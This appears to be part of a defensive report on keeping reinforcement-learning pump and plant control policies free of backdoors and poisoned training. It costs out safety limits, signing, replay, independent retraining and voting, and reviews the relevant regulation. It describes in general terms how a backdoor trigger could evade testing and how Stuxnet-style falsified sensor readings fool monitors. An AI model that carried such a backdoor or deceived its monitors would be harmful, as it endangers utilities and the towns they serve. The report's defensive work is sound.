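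A limit on the running controller could be calculated without the pipeline that trained the policy. A filter for a tank needs only the conservation equation, the tank's dimensions and the pumps' flows, and an engineer can take the dimensions from the drawings and measure the flows in a few pump tests. For a complicated chemical process, however, a simulator may be the only practical way to calculate the safe range, and then the limit depends on the same pipeline as the policy.

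The sensors are another shared component. In the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) points out that a monitor in the SCADA system would also have received the false readings, and that only one measuring the motors directly could have detected the attack. A filter that uses the same level sensor as the policy has this weakness, which a separate float switch avoids.

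### Recall and rebuilding

Suppose the limit on one town's controller overrides the policy 40 times in a night and then switches to the backup schedule. The tank is safe, but the cause could be a backdoor, a bug or a faulty sensor. The override log records the actions the policy proposed, but not the engine, data or libraries used to train it, and the vendor may have sold policies from the same engine to 30 other towns. Signed provenance records would allow a recall of the affected policies. Without them, each town has to wait for its own limit to trip, and a town with a badly set limit may get no warning.

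The town also needs a replacement policy, because staying on the backup schedule has a continuing cost. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the trusted controller cost 19% more to run than the learned policy. If the utility signed its data export and kept the recipe, it can go back to files it knows are unaltered, replace the suspect engine and retrain. Otherwise the new policy may have the same backdoor. A limit that has never tripped is also no evidence that the policy is clean, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

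Safeguards on the training pipeline cannot stop a pump. They also do little when an untampered policy meets conditions it never trained on. Yang and colleagues' learned policy had almost twice the worst-case risk when demand was unfamiliar, and no signature or replay would have prevented that. The safeguards don't help against an intruder who bypasses the policy and sends commands through SCADA, either. A float switch with its own relay would still work in both situations.

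### Where each kind of spending does most

For one town with a slow tank, limits should come first. A float switch, level rules written from the drawings, timers on the pumps and a daily budget would prevent the worst outcomes from all six corruption cases. Next, the utility should sign the policy and its inputs, which makes it possible to recall and rebuild the policy. It should also sign the limits' code and settings, and have someone other than the policy's vendor write them.

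Independent retraining is harder to justify for that town. It becomes worth considering where damage happens within seconds, where the slow losses are large, or where engineers can calculate the safe range only with a simulator. In the last case, a second simulator may be more useful for checking the limit than for training a second policy. For a vendor with hundreds of customers, protecting the pipeline becomes a higher priority, because one corrupt component can reach every site and a limit at one site can't be used to find the others that have it.

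## What the measures cost

For a single town, protecting the training of a pump policy would probably cost more than the policy saves. All four safeguards together would cost the water utility roughly $320,000 to $660,000 in the first year, while its pumps use about $150,000 of electricity. Computing makes up less than 4% of this cost. Most of the rest pays engineers to build extra simulators, write separate training code and test the results at the plant.

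These totals combine published prices with assumptions, because no one seems to have published a budget for applying any of the four safeguards to a control policy.

### The price of a training run

The slow part of training a pump policy is the hydraulic simulation. In *Gym4ReaL*, simulating one week of a small network with two tanks, two pumps and 22 junctions took 72.9 seconds on a laptop chip, or about 0.43 seconds for each of the 168 hourly steps. The policy trained on 100 simulated weeks, which is about two hours of simulation, or 16 hours if each of the eight parallel copies ran 100 weeks.

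The utility's policy acts every minute and would need far more steps. Ten million, or 19 years of simulated pumping, is a generous assumption:

10,000,000 × 0.43 seconds ≈ 1,200 hours.

One rented server can split this work among many copies of the simulator. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* trained its policies on one Amazon server with 15 worker processes. If 15 copies each ran at the laptop's speed, the utility's training run would take 80 hours and, at an assumed $5 an hour, cost $400.

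### The price of a simulator

Cities regularly buy models of their water networks, and the contracts are often public. Newton Daily News' *Hydraulic modeling services allows city to analyze and optimize water systems* (2025) reports a fee of $27,440 in Newton, Iowa. The work takes two to three months and includes collecting the city's records, setting up the model and calibrating it, with field tests at hydrants. Conroe, Texas, agreed to pay $196,670 to combine its many separate models into one and add new wells and plants to it, according to Community Impact's *Conroe City Council greenlights systemwide water modeling evaluation* (2025).

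Digital twins can cost much more. These are simulators that engineers keep matched to a particular plant, often with live data. JVWCD's *Digital Twin Pilot at SERWTP* estimates $400,000 to $700,000 for a pilot at one water treatment plant. Arcadis (2024) announced a three-year, $5.7 million project for Houston, which includes updating the city's whole network model and monitoring individual customers' meters. A pump schedule for two tanks doesn't need work on that scale, so the budget uses Newton's price as its lower figure and Conroe's as its upper one.

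Both cities bought their models for planning, and such models need more work before they can be used to train a policy. *Gym4ReaL* had to adapt another Python interface to EPANET because WNTR, the most widely used one, could not stop after each step to let a policy act. The budget counts this kind of work as staff time.

A simulator also needs upkeep. A Minnesota city whose model dated from 2009–2010 budgeted up to $64,800 for an update and a 20-year forecast of water use, according to *Approve the SEH Professional Services Contract* (2024). The City of Santa Ana pays $75,000 a year under a consulting contract that may include updating and recalibrating its model.

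A utility with two simulators would have to pay for modelling work on both, unless it let one go out of date. Fresno, California, already owned a model of its 1,800 miles of pipe when Carbajal (2016), in *Approve Professional Consultant Services Agreement with Akel Engineering Group*, asked the council for up to $600,000 for three years of modelling work. The city still pays for on-call modelling, and Aly and De George (2026), in *Approve the First Amendment to the Consultant Services Agreement*, put the new ceiling at $180,000, an increase of $60,000.

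### A budget for the pump schedule

The budget uses assumed rates of $150 an hour for an engineer, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, and 25 cents to store a gigabyte for a year. P marks a published figure, D a figure derived from others, and A an assumption. The last row gives the added cost of a third policy and a voter for a utility that has already paid for independent retraining.

| Safeguard | Computing | Storage, per year | Staff time | Simulator | Validation at the plant | Each later update |
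|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and versioning | $32 (D) | $13 (D) | 15 days (A), $18,000 (D) | None | 1 day (A), $1,200 (D) | 1 day (A), $1,200 (D) |
| Exact replay | $4,000 (D) | $3 (D) | 20 days (A), $24,000 (D) | None | None | 3 days (A) and computing, $7,600 (D) |
| Independent retraining | $4,000 (D) | $3 (D) | 60 days (A), $72,000 (D) | $27,440 to $196,670 (P) | 15 days (A), $18,000 (D) | 10 days (A) and computing, $16,000 (D) |
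| Third policy and voter | $4,000 (D) | $3 (D) | 80 days (A), $96,000 (D) | $27,440 to $196,670 (P) | 20 days (A), $24,000 (D) | 12 days (A) and computing, $18,400 (D) |

Without later updates, the first-year totals are about $19,000 for signing, $28,000 for replay, $121,000 to $291,000 for retraining, and $151,000 to $321,000 for the third policy and voter.

The $32 for signing is 8% of the $400 cost of one training run, and 8% is the highest overhead that Spoczynski and colleagues measured for attested training. The other computing figures each cover ten runs. Replay uses one run for each of the ten agreed seeds, while retraining produces ten clean policies to show how much policies differ without tampering. The storage figures assume 50 gigabytes for signed artifacts and 10 gigabytes for each of the other safeguards.

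If the auditor has a different type of chip from the vendor, replay also needs the rounding log. Srivastava and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 40% for the trainer and 70% for the auditor. At those slowdowns, ten runs would cost the vendor $1,600 more and the auditor $2,800 more. The log would take up about a terabyte and cost $265 a year to store.

Signing could also cost more than the budget allows. The signing software is free, and the budget assumes that the utility uses a public log. If the utility ran its own signing service, it would spend another $15,600 a year, assuming a small server at $100 a month and one day of maintenance a month.

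There is no standard price for having an outsider verify a learned control policy. If the vendor's original work cost $250,000, which is also an assumption, replay would add 11% to the project's cost, and independent retraining would add 49% to 116%. The upper figure fits an old rule for software, given in Shape of Code, that N independent versions cost around N times as much as one.

### Validation in a real building

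The allowance for validation at the plant may be too low. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a heating policy in a simulation of a house in Madrid and then ran it in the real, occupied house. The house has 13 heating zones, so controlling it is a much smaller job than controlling an industrial plant.

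The house's sensors didn't provide two of the readings the policy relied on in simulation, so the researchers had to return to the simulation and retrain it. Outdoor humidity and sunlight also differed from the weather file, so they adjusted the simulated weather. Indoor humidity still didn't match, which they traced to showers taken with the bathroom door open. They extended the building model so that damp air could spread between rooms.

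A second party with its own simulator would have to make many of the same corrections. Every change that leads to a new policy is also an update that needs new signatures, another replay and another comparison. Three updates during commissioning would add about $130,000 if the utility applied all four safeguards each time. The utility would spend less if it waited until the vendor's policy had stopped changing before replaying or retraining it, and used the policy only to advise operators until then.

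### When computing costs more than engineering

Computing for all four safeguards costs about $12,000, compared with at least $308,000 for engineering. The total cost therefore doesn't depend much on the assumed price of a server. If servers cost five times as much, computing would still be only about a sixth of the lower total.

If a slower simulator took 11 seconds per step instead of 0.43, a training run would cost about $10,000, and 30 runs would cost as much as the engineering. *Gym4ReaL* warns that larger networks would need much more powerful hardware, because EPANET's designers did not intend it for this kind of training. A detailed model of a whole city, or of a chemical process, could well be that slow. For pump scheduling, engineers can usually avoid the problem by merging most of the pipes into a few.

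Frequent updates also raise computing's share, because the utility builds its simulators once but trains again for every update. One update under all four safeguards costs

$1,200 + $7,600 + $16,000 + $18,400 = $43,200,

of which $12,000 is computing. A utility that updates its policy once a year could perhaps absorb this. With monthly updates, the bill would be $518,000 a year, more than the lower estimate for setting up all four safeguards. Each update takes 26 days of staff time, and if automation cut this to less than ten days, computing would become the larger item.

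Signing and replay together cost $8,800 per update, so the utility could apply both to every update and retrain independently only when the simulator, the reward code or the training library changes. Monthly updates that only add recent operating data would then not be independently retrained, so an attacker who can falsify sensor readings would have up to a year before anyone compared the result with a separately trained policy.

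### The effect of AI coding tools

AI makes a second simulator cheaper, but mostly by reducing the cost of writing code. It doesn't send anyone out to open a hydrant or measure a pump's flow. Suppose half of Newton's $27,440 paid for collecting records and field tests, and AI cut the cost of the other half by 80%. The model would then cost

$13,720 + 0.2 × $13,720 ≈ $16,500.

Suppose also that 40 of the 60 staff days for retraining are programming, and AI reduces them to eight. Independent retraining would then cost about $72,000 at the lower end instead of $121,000, a saving of about 40%. The work at the plant and the comparison of policies would cost the same as before.

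AI also makes it affordable to write a new hydraulic engine, which few utilities would have considered a few years ago, but it is hard to know whether the new engine is correct. To judge the AI-written programs in their experiment, Ron and colleagues needed a reference program with 82 tests of its own. EPANET could serve as the reference for a new engine, but if EPANET itself is under suspicion, somebody has to settle disagreements between the two by calculation or by measurements at the plant.

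Cheap AI-written versions can still be worth having, even though they often share mistakes. In the same experiment, a majority vote among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

A second version also offsets part of its cost by helping to test the first. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a project in which three teams each wrote a version of the same protection program for a nuclear reactor. Running the versions on the same inputs and investigating every difference in their outputs exposed 31 of 33 known faults, without anyone working out the right answers beforehand. In two other experiments, this method found smaller shares, 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270, but more laborious methods did no better.

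Bishop also raises the objection that the money for extra versions could instead pay for more testing and analysis of a single one. That may well be a better use of the money for accidental faults. The objection is less convincing for sabotage, because more tests of one policy are very unlikely to hit a trigger, whereas a clean second engine can expose tampered training steps directly.

### Sharing the cost among many towns

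A vendor or shared laboratory that serves many towns can spread some of these costs. It needs to set up signing and replay only once and can reuse most of its training code, but not one town's pipe network or flow tests in another.

Suppose all the staff time for setting up signing and replay is shareable, along with three-quarters of the staff time for retraining and voting. That is 140 days, or $168,000. With N towns, the lower estimate for the first year becomes

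cost per town = $168,000 / N + $152,000.

For 30 towns, this comes to about $158,000 each, roughly half of what one town would pay alone. Adding more towns would save almost nothing, because most of the remaining cost is for local work.

The two cheaper safeguards benefit much more. Signing would fall from $19,000 to about $1,800 per town, and replay from $28,000 to about $4,800, most of it for computing. For makers of standard equipment, such as packaged cooling units, one simulator may be accurate enough for every unit of the same model, so independent retraining could cost only a few hundred dollars per customer, plus any on-site validation.

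A laboratory that serves 30 towns is also a more attractive target, so some of the money saved should go towards protecting it and having another organisation repeat a sample of its work.

### Delays, vendor prices and operator time

The measures also delay updates. If retraining and comparison add three weeks to an update, the plant runs the old policy for those three weeks. The delay usually wastes little electricity, but it matters if the update fixes a dangerous mistake. In that case, the utility should either switch to its hand-written schedule while the checks continue or install the new policy after only a signature check and replay.

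The vendor will probably charge more, because it has to make training repeatable, open its recipe to an auditor and accept that a competitor may train a policy for the same pumps. An increase of 10 to 20% on the assumed $250,000 would add $25,000 to $50,000, roughly the cost of replay or more. A utility can limit the increase by including the safeguards in its call for bids, before it depends on one vendor.

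Each additional party also takes up the utility's staff time. Bishop mentions a NASA experiment in which each programming team asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, compared with 11 in a later experiment by other researchers. At half an hour per answer, that is 75 hours per team instead of 5.5. Writing a clear statement of the plant's aims before anyone starts training is therefore one of the cheapest ways to reduce the cost of retraining.

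Voting adds a continuing cost because operators have to check disagreements. At an assumed $60 an hour, 130 hours of checking a year would cost $7,800.

### Comparison with the savings

The utility's pumps need about 145 kilowatts to meet the town's demand. At an assumed 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of pumping costs

145 × 8,760 × $0.12 ≈ $152,000.

Estimates of how much a learned policy would save vary widely. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* reports that, in simulated tests on a real utility's network, its policy cut costs by 0.56% compared with the operators' historical decisions. When the researchers limited the policy to 12 actions a day, the saving fell to 0.25%. For the example utility, these savings would be worth about $850 and $380 a year. The policy's main benefit was up to 87% fewer violations of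 tank-level limits, which may matter more to a water utility than its electricity bill.

Yang and colleagues report much more favourable results for rooftop tanks, with savings of 16% for the learned policy alone and 6.4% under the stricter risk budget. Savings of that size would be worth about $24,000 or $9,800 a year to the utility. These tests were also simulations, and used a different kind of network and a different baseline.

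Measured savings from a running plant would be better evidence, but they are hard to obtain. Manjavacas and colleagues ran their policy in the Madrid house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 and kept the rooms mostly within the comfort limits, but they did not compare its energy use with an ordinary controller's. The floors hold heat for so long that switching between controllers would have distorted the results, and changes in the weather and the residents' habits would have made any comparison doubtful.

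Even the highest of these savings would not pay for all four safeguards. If the utility spread the lower first-year cost over five years and updated its policy once a year, it would pay about $107,000 a year. A plant would need an annual energy bill of $670,000 for a 16% saving to cover that, $1.7 million for a 6.4% saving, and $19 million for a 0.56% saving. These figures exclude the price of the policy itself.

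Arguably, the safeguards should instead be judged like insurance, by the damage they prevent. Suppose a successful attack would cost the town $5 million. To justify their cost, all four safeguards together would have to reduce the chance of a successful attack by about two percentage points a year. Signing alone, at about $5,000 a year, would have to reduce it by only 0.1 points. Nobody knows the actual probability, but a reduction of 0.1 points is much more plausible for a small town, especially if a float switch already prevents the worst damage.

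If a town expects a learned policy to save it $850 a year, keeping its hand-written schedule is cheaper than protecting the policy. At a large plant with an energy bill in the millions, giving up the policy could cost more than protecting it, so paying for independent retraining is reasonable.

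## Whether utilities and plant operators could adopt these measures

A plant that can pay for independent retraining may still lack the engineers, the contract terms or any legal reason to do it. Of the four safeguards, only signing resembles something utilities already do. The main rules and official guidance for industrial control do not require exact replay, independent retraining or voting between policies. How much that matters depends partly on whether learned policies run equipment or only advise operators.

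### Advice and direct control

A learned policy controls a plant directly if its output goes to the equipment without a person approving each action. It is advisory if an operator reads the output and then decides what to do. A backdoor in an advisory policy can affect the plant only if the operator accepts the bad advice. The operator would probably notice a plan to drain a tank, but is much less likely to notice a slightly wasteful schedule, especially after accepting hundreds of good ones.

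Grid companies mostly use machine learning for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes it as a source of real-time recommendations for control-room staff. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes a California pilot in which an AI assistant helps operators work through equipment outage reports. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning for balancing generation, dispatching batteries and switching lines, but the Idaho report finds that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control.

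Its main example of automation that already works is a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and spared customers more than 48,000 minutes without power. Stewart and colleagues say it both reroutes power automatically and sends crews to replace transformers early, so direct control may account for only part of the benefit.

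Some operators of cooling systems and chemical plants have gone further by letting learned systems control equipment directly. Google announced in 2018 that a learned system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, after an earlier version had only made recommendations. In 2023 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had adopted its reinforcement-learning controller, which had run part of a distillation process for 35 days in a 2022 trial. These cases show that direct control is practical, but not how common it is.

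Google trained its own policy, so its main worry under case 3 (a trainer who departs from the recipe) would be a dishonest employee. ENEOS Materials depends on a supplier, like the water utility. Stewart and colleagues expect well-resourced electric utilities to build some of their own tools and smaller utilities to buy theirs.

A utility can also acquire a learned model without setting out to buy one. Itron, a maker of electricity meters, is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that AI models can run in the meter. Voltage optimisation is one possible use. If such devices begin to control voltage, utilities could acquire learned policies through routine equipment replacement, and the people who order meters are unlikely to ask which simulator the maker used for training.

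### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

The most detailed guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

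CISA and its partners advise operators to limit direct control by AI unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also advise keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Their worked example is an advisory AI system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance.

Several of their recommendations are similar to signing and versioning. Operators should know where their training data are stored, keep control of them and decide who may change them. They should also ask vendors where the AI models in a product come from, and request a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components.

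A bill of materials normally describes what the customer receives, so it would be of limited help with the pump policy. The vendor's list could correctly name the neural-network library on the utility's server but leave out the hydraulic engine, the reward code and the training data, which all stay on the vendor's computers. CISA applies the same minimum contents to AI as to other software, although it points to work by the G7 countries on possible additions. The simulator version and the hash of the training data would be good additions.

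The guidance does not mention reproducible training, retraining by a second party or ensembles, and some of its advice makes retraining harder. It warns that network diagrams and schematics are highly valuable to attackers, and that collecting a plant's operating data in one place helps them plan a more targeted attack. A second party needs this kind of material to retrain the policy. The utility could reduce the risk by having the consultancy train its policy on the utility's own computers, but a small utility may have nobody to run them.

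Voting can conflict with a different recommendation, CISA's advice that operators know how a system's false alarms compare with the number of real events. The two-policy alarm in the pump example would do very badly by this measure, because it raises over 5,000 false alarms for every true one. Majority voting fits the advice better.

### Mandatory rules for the electricity grid

North America's main electricity grid has binding security rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards sort grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact categories.

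Two of these standards are relevant to signing. CIP-010 requires utilities to verify the source and integrity of new software before installing it on high- and medium-impact systems. CIP-013 requires them to have a plan for managing supply-chain risks when they buy such systems, including how they will check the integrity of the vendor's software. Together, the standards cover much of case 1, in which someone swaps or edits the finished policy, but neither covers how the vendor trained the policy.

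Even the protection against swapping has large gaps. CIP-010 requires the check only if the supplier provides a way to do it, so a utility has no duty to check releases that its vendor does not sign. It is also unclear whether a new weights file counts as new software or as a change of settings. Most grid systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, as FERC points out in its rule on those systems.

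Another gap is the exception for equipment that cannot comply. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved new versions of both standards, along with nine others. The new wording exempts a utility from certain requirements if it can show that a system is incapable of the required action, and lets it choose an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. A sealed controller containing a learned policy might qualify if the utility cannot read out the weights. FERC was concerned that utilities could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set clear criteria and require utilities to report each use.

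New rules for learned policies would take years. Even the Order No. 919 changes, which mainly let utilities use newer technology, are set to take four years. NERC submitted them in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and by NERC's schedule they become mandatory in July 2028.

In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen its supply-chain rules and extend them to more network-connected equipment within 18 months of the order taking effect. *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, published by Fortress Information Security, which sells supply-chain security services, describes the resulting proposal. Before deploying a vendor's product, a utility would have to repeat its risk assessment if the last one was more than 24 months old for a high-impact system, or 36 months for a medium-impact one. A vendor that retrains every month could release 24 or 36 policies between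 assessments. This schedule suits equipment that changes slowly, but a learned policy would also need a check at every release.

### How the grid industry ranks the risk

NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes poisoned training data as a risk for early adopters of AI. In its scenario, a poisoned dataset makes automatic voltage systems switch transformer settings back and forth until some customers lose power.

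The electricity companies that answered the survey ranked attacks on AI tools 18th. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) ranked these attacks 21st of 22 risks after combining that result with its own scoring. On NERC's five-point scale, they scored 2.25 for likelihood, lower than every other risk except slow regulation. Compromised supply chains came first.

NERC's low ranking is reasonable as long as few learned policies control the grid directly. The ranking is less precise than it looks, because NERC describes its method as qualitative and advises readers to treat the scores as rough categories. A backdoor in a third-party policy is also a supply-chain attack, so it falls under both the highest-ranked risk and one of the lowest.

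This classification affects which defences NERC considers. The roadmap matches each risk with measures that would reduce it. It lists 15 kinds of measure for supply-chain attacks, including configuration management and checks on third parties, but only one for attacks on AI tools, an incident response plan. NERC may have intended the supply-chain measures to cover AI as well, but a utility that looked only at the AI row would find nothing about preventing tampering.

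The roadmap proposes no standard specific to AI. One of its most urgent proposals is to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for remote access to low-impact systems. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation by a NERC manager, lists May 2026 as the start of work on that rule. The industry seems very unlikely to accept mandatory retraining by a second party while it is still working on login requirements. The roadmap also recommends guidance on judging vendors' security assurances and attestations, and that guidance could cover signed training records with little extra effort.

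### Industrial standards and European law

Process plants and water utilities are mostly outside NERC's authority. Many industrial companies instead use IEC 62443, an international family of standards for control system security, which becomes binding when a contract or national rule refers to it. It requires suppliers to provide a way to verify the integrity of a product's files and to manage the risks of components from elsewhere. It also calls for some independence between a product's developers and its security testers. This requirement is a useful starting point for an outside review of a training recipe, but it doesn't oblige the testers to build a second product.

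The EU's AI Act is more specific about training. It treats AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must document how they developed them, manage the quality of their training data and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and corrupt pre-trained components. Those duties are directly relevant to cases 2, 5 and 6, though the Act lets the provider choose the measures. It mentions redundancy as one way to make a system robust but does not require it.

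These duties now start in December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as water supply, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. They might not apply to the pump policy. If its purpose is to save electricity and a separate float switch protects the tank, the vendor could argue that it is not a safety component. For uses such as water supply, providers generally assess their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee that an outsider examines the training.

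The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts. Its main duties begin in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to protect the integrity of their software, deliver updates securely, check third-party components and draw up a bill of materials covering at least the main components. In European plants, this law will probably do more to spread signing than the AI Act, because it also covers controllers and software without AI.

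| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | What comes closest to signing and versioning | What comes closest to the other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Component lists and control over training data | Testing before use |
| CIP-010 and CIP-013 | Owners of high- and medium-impact grid systems | Checks on delivered software | None |
| IEC 62443 | Companies bound by a contract or national rule | Integrity checks on product files | Independent security testers |
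| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Records of development and data | Redundancy, as an option |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of digital products | Secure updates and component lists | Checks on outside components |

None of the five requires repeating a training run, training a second policy, comparing policies in operation or keeping a signed chain of records from the training data to the weights. A vendor could still use such a chain as evidence for several of the things they do require.

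### Staff, equipment and bargaining power

A large grid operator has the best chance of using all four safeguards. Stewart and colleagues find that larger electric utilities can test several AI tools, often in their own test facilities or with research institutions, and have more formal processes for managing risk. Utilities under the stricter CIP tiers already check software before installing it, and checking a weights file the same way would take little work.

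Large companies do not always keep good records, however. NERC found persistent gaps across the industry in identifying equipment, managing configurations and installing patches. A company that cannot list all the devices on its network will struggle to list everything that influenced a policy. It should probably complete its device list before paying to retrain the policy.

A small water utility has very little influence over its vendor. Stewart and colleagues report that small electric utilities often lack the negotiating power to get a product changed and the freedom to try several products, and small water utilities are unlikely to do better. More than 97% of public water systems in the United States serve 10,000 people or fewer, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2024 the EPA announced that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating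 basic requirements for assessing risks and planning for emergencies, and some had never changed their default passwords.

Electricity regulation gives some idea of what regulators consider affordable. FERC estimates that its new rule for low-impact systems will cost each of 406 small entities $33,938, including three years of paperwork, and does not consider this a significant burden. Signing the pump policy would cost less than that in its first year, and exact replay would cost about $28,000, but independent retraining would cost at least three times as much as the rule. However, the companies FERC counts as small can have up to 500 employees, while a town's waterworks may have only a handful.

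Light regulation can bring learned policies to small operators sooner. Stewart and colleagues observe that many small electric utilities moved to cloud services quickly because they faced fewer restrictions, and expect the same with AI. The first buyers of learned controllers may therefore include some of the organisations least able to check them.

**A process plant**, such as a refinery or chemical works, often has its own control engineers and a simulator left over from designing the plant or training its operators. If the vendor did not use that simulator, the plant already has part of what it needs to retrain the policy independently. It may also have separate safety systems that will keep working if the policy fails. But it may depend on one supplier for its whole control system, and that supplier may be the only company able to connect a learned policy to it.

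Old equipment makes all three measures harder to adopt. CISA notes that many plants use older devices without standard data formats or much computing power. Such a controller may be unable to check a signature, in which case a newer server in front of it has to do the check. Voting requires the most new equipment, since several policies and a voter have to run inside the plant. A chemical works that stops for maintenance only every few years may have to wait years to install them.

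Isolated networks are less of an obstacle. Replay and retraining take place outside the plant, and a server without an internet connection can verify signatures if the operator has already installed the vendor's public key. Working outside the plant also fits CISA's preference for pushing data out of the control network over giving outsiders continuous access to it.

### Lessons from earlier safeguards

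Signed software became common because vendors sign it and computers check the signatures automatically, so phone owners don't have to decide whether to verify an update. Industrial equipment has been slower to adopt signing, and CIP-010 still allows for suppliers that provide no means of verification. Signing could become common for control policies too if control-system makers built the check into their servers and made it hard to switch off.

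Regulators and large buyers are a major reason component lists have spread. Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for new internet-connected medical devices to give the regulator such a list, called a software bill of materials. A manufacturer that refuses cannot sell the device, which is a much stronger incentive than advising hospitals to ask for a list. No comparable body has to approve pump-scheduling software before water utilities can use it. A required list can also be incomplete, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found when they examined what machine-learning projects recorded.

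Independent verification has a long history in aviation and nuclear power. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer to do much of the verification of the most critical programs. In the nuclear industry, IEEE 1012 describes verification by a group whose management, budget and technical work are separate from the developer's. These practices show that companies can open confidential work to outsiders when they need approval to operate.

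The comparison supports some of the safeguards more than others. An independent verifier usually examines and tests the developer's program rather than writing another. The closest equivalent for a policy is an outside engineer who reads the training recipe and replays the training. Independent retraining and voting both go well beyond that, although some aircraft and reactor systems have used separately written programs.

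The economics also differ. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of verifying one program over hundreds of aircraft and may leave that program unchanged for years, while the pump policy serves one town and may change every month.

### Purchase contracts

Operators could start using contracts immediately, since they don't need a new law. CISA recommends negotiating for details of a product's AI features, and a document from NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, advises companies to put security requirements into their procurement language and then monitor compliance. For the pump policy, the contract could require the vendor to:

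- sign every release, with a manifest that includes the simulator version and the hash of the utility's data
- let a named auditor replay the training under a confidentiality agreement
- report any corrupt component it discovers, even if the utility's policy still passes its tests
- let the utility switch the policy off without losing technical support
- leave the recipe, and a usable copy of the simulator, with a third party

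The last item protects the utility if the vendor goes out of business, a concern Stewart and colleagues raise about companies that don't last as long as the equipment they support. Without the simulator, nobody could replay the old policy or investigate it properly.

A small utility acting alone cannot insist on these terms, and a vendor may sell to less demanding customers instead. Small utilities could address this by purchasing together or by copying a large utility's contract. A harder problem is that a utility with no machine-learning staff may pay extra for the right to an audit and never order one. It would do better to make the first replay a condition of payment.

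### Vendor certification

Certification would move the work of checking vendors from thousands of buyers to a few specialists. An assessor could confirm that a vendor signs its artifacts, protects its keys, keeps complete recipes and can replay a sample of its training runs. A small utility would only have to look for the certificate. This is the most promising way to reach operators with no bargaining power. Assessors already certify industrial products and development processes against IEC 62443.

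A certificate describes how a vendor normally works, so it cannot show that a particular policy is free of backdoors. An engineer could add a backdoor to one town's version after the assessor leaves, or the vendor could unknowingly train a policy with a malicious simulator. Certification would be more convincing if the assessor also replayed a few releases each year, chosen at random after delivery.

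CISA warns that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Somebody would have to write certification criteria before a certification scheme could begin. A scheme limited to signing and replay would be much quicker to set up than one that tried to certify the policy's behaviour, because assessors can test hashes and training records objectively.

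### Shared laboratories

A shared laboratory could employ specialists that individual towns cannot. The US Department of Energy already supports related work. The *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* from CESER, the department's cybersecurity office, describes a programme to expand an AI test facility, improve tools for testing supply chains and secure AI systems that operate energy infrastructure. Replay for learned policies would be a natural addition.

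Small utilities are also used to sharing services. Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private generative AI system and now offers it to other rural electric cooperatives, according to Stewart and colleagues. The system supports office and field work rather than plant control, but the same arrangement could work for checking control policies. One organisation with enough staff would build the service, and neighbouring utilities would pay to use it.

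The laboratory would have to hold many towns' drawings and operating data, the kind of concentration CISA warns about. It could reduce this risk by focusing on replay and on recalculating training steps with a second engine, and by deleting each town's files afterwards. It should keep only the hashes, for use in a recall. The laboratory would also need a steady income, since public programmes can lose their funding and a policy may need checking for as long as it runs.

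### Insurers

Insurers can change operators' behaviour faster than legislators can, because they can ask for a safeguard at the next renewal. Many already ask about multi-factor authentication before they sell cyber insurance. They could also ask whether an operator's server rejects unsigned control policies, and they could check the answer.

Insurers have little basis for demanding more. Without known losses from backdoored policies, an insurer cannot calculate how much independent retraining would save it. Asking for a float switch would probably prevent more losses for the same money. Insurance may also exclude losses caused by the most capable attackers. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks, and an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses it will not cover.

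### Verdict for each safeguard and operator

| Safeguard | Large grid operator | Small water utility | Process plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and versioning | Feasible now, as an extension of existing software checks | Feasible if the vendor signs and the server checks automatically | Feasible now, through the supplier's contract |
| Exact replay | Feasible for policies it trains or commissions, but not for sealed devices | Feasible only through a certified vendor or shared laboratory | Feasible if the supplier opens its recipe |
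| Independent retraining | Worth considering for a few policies that could do serious damage quickly | Unrealistic for a single town | Feasible at large plants that have their own simulator |
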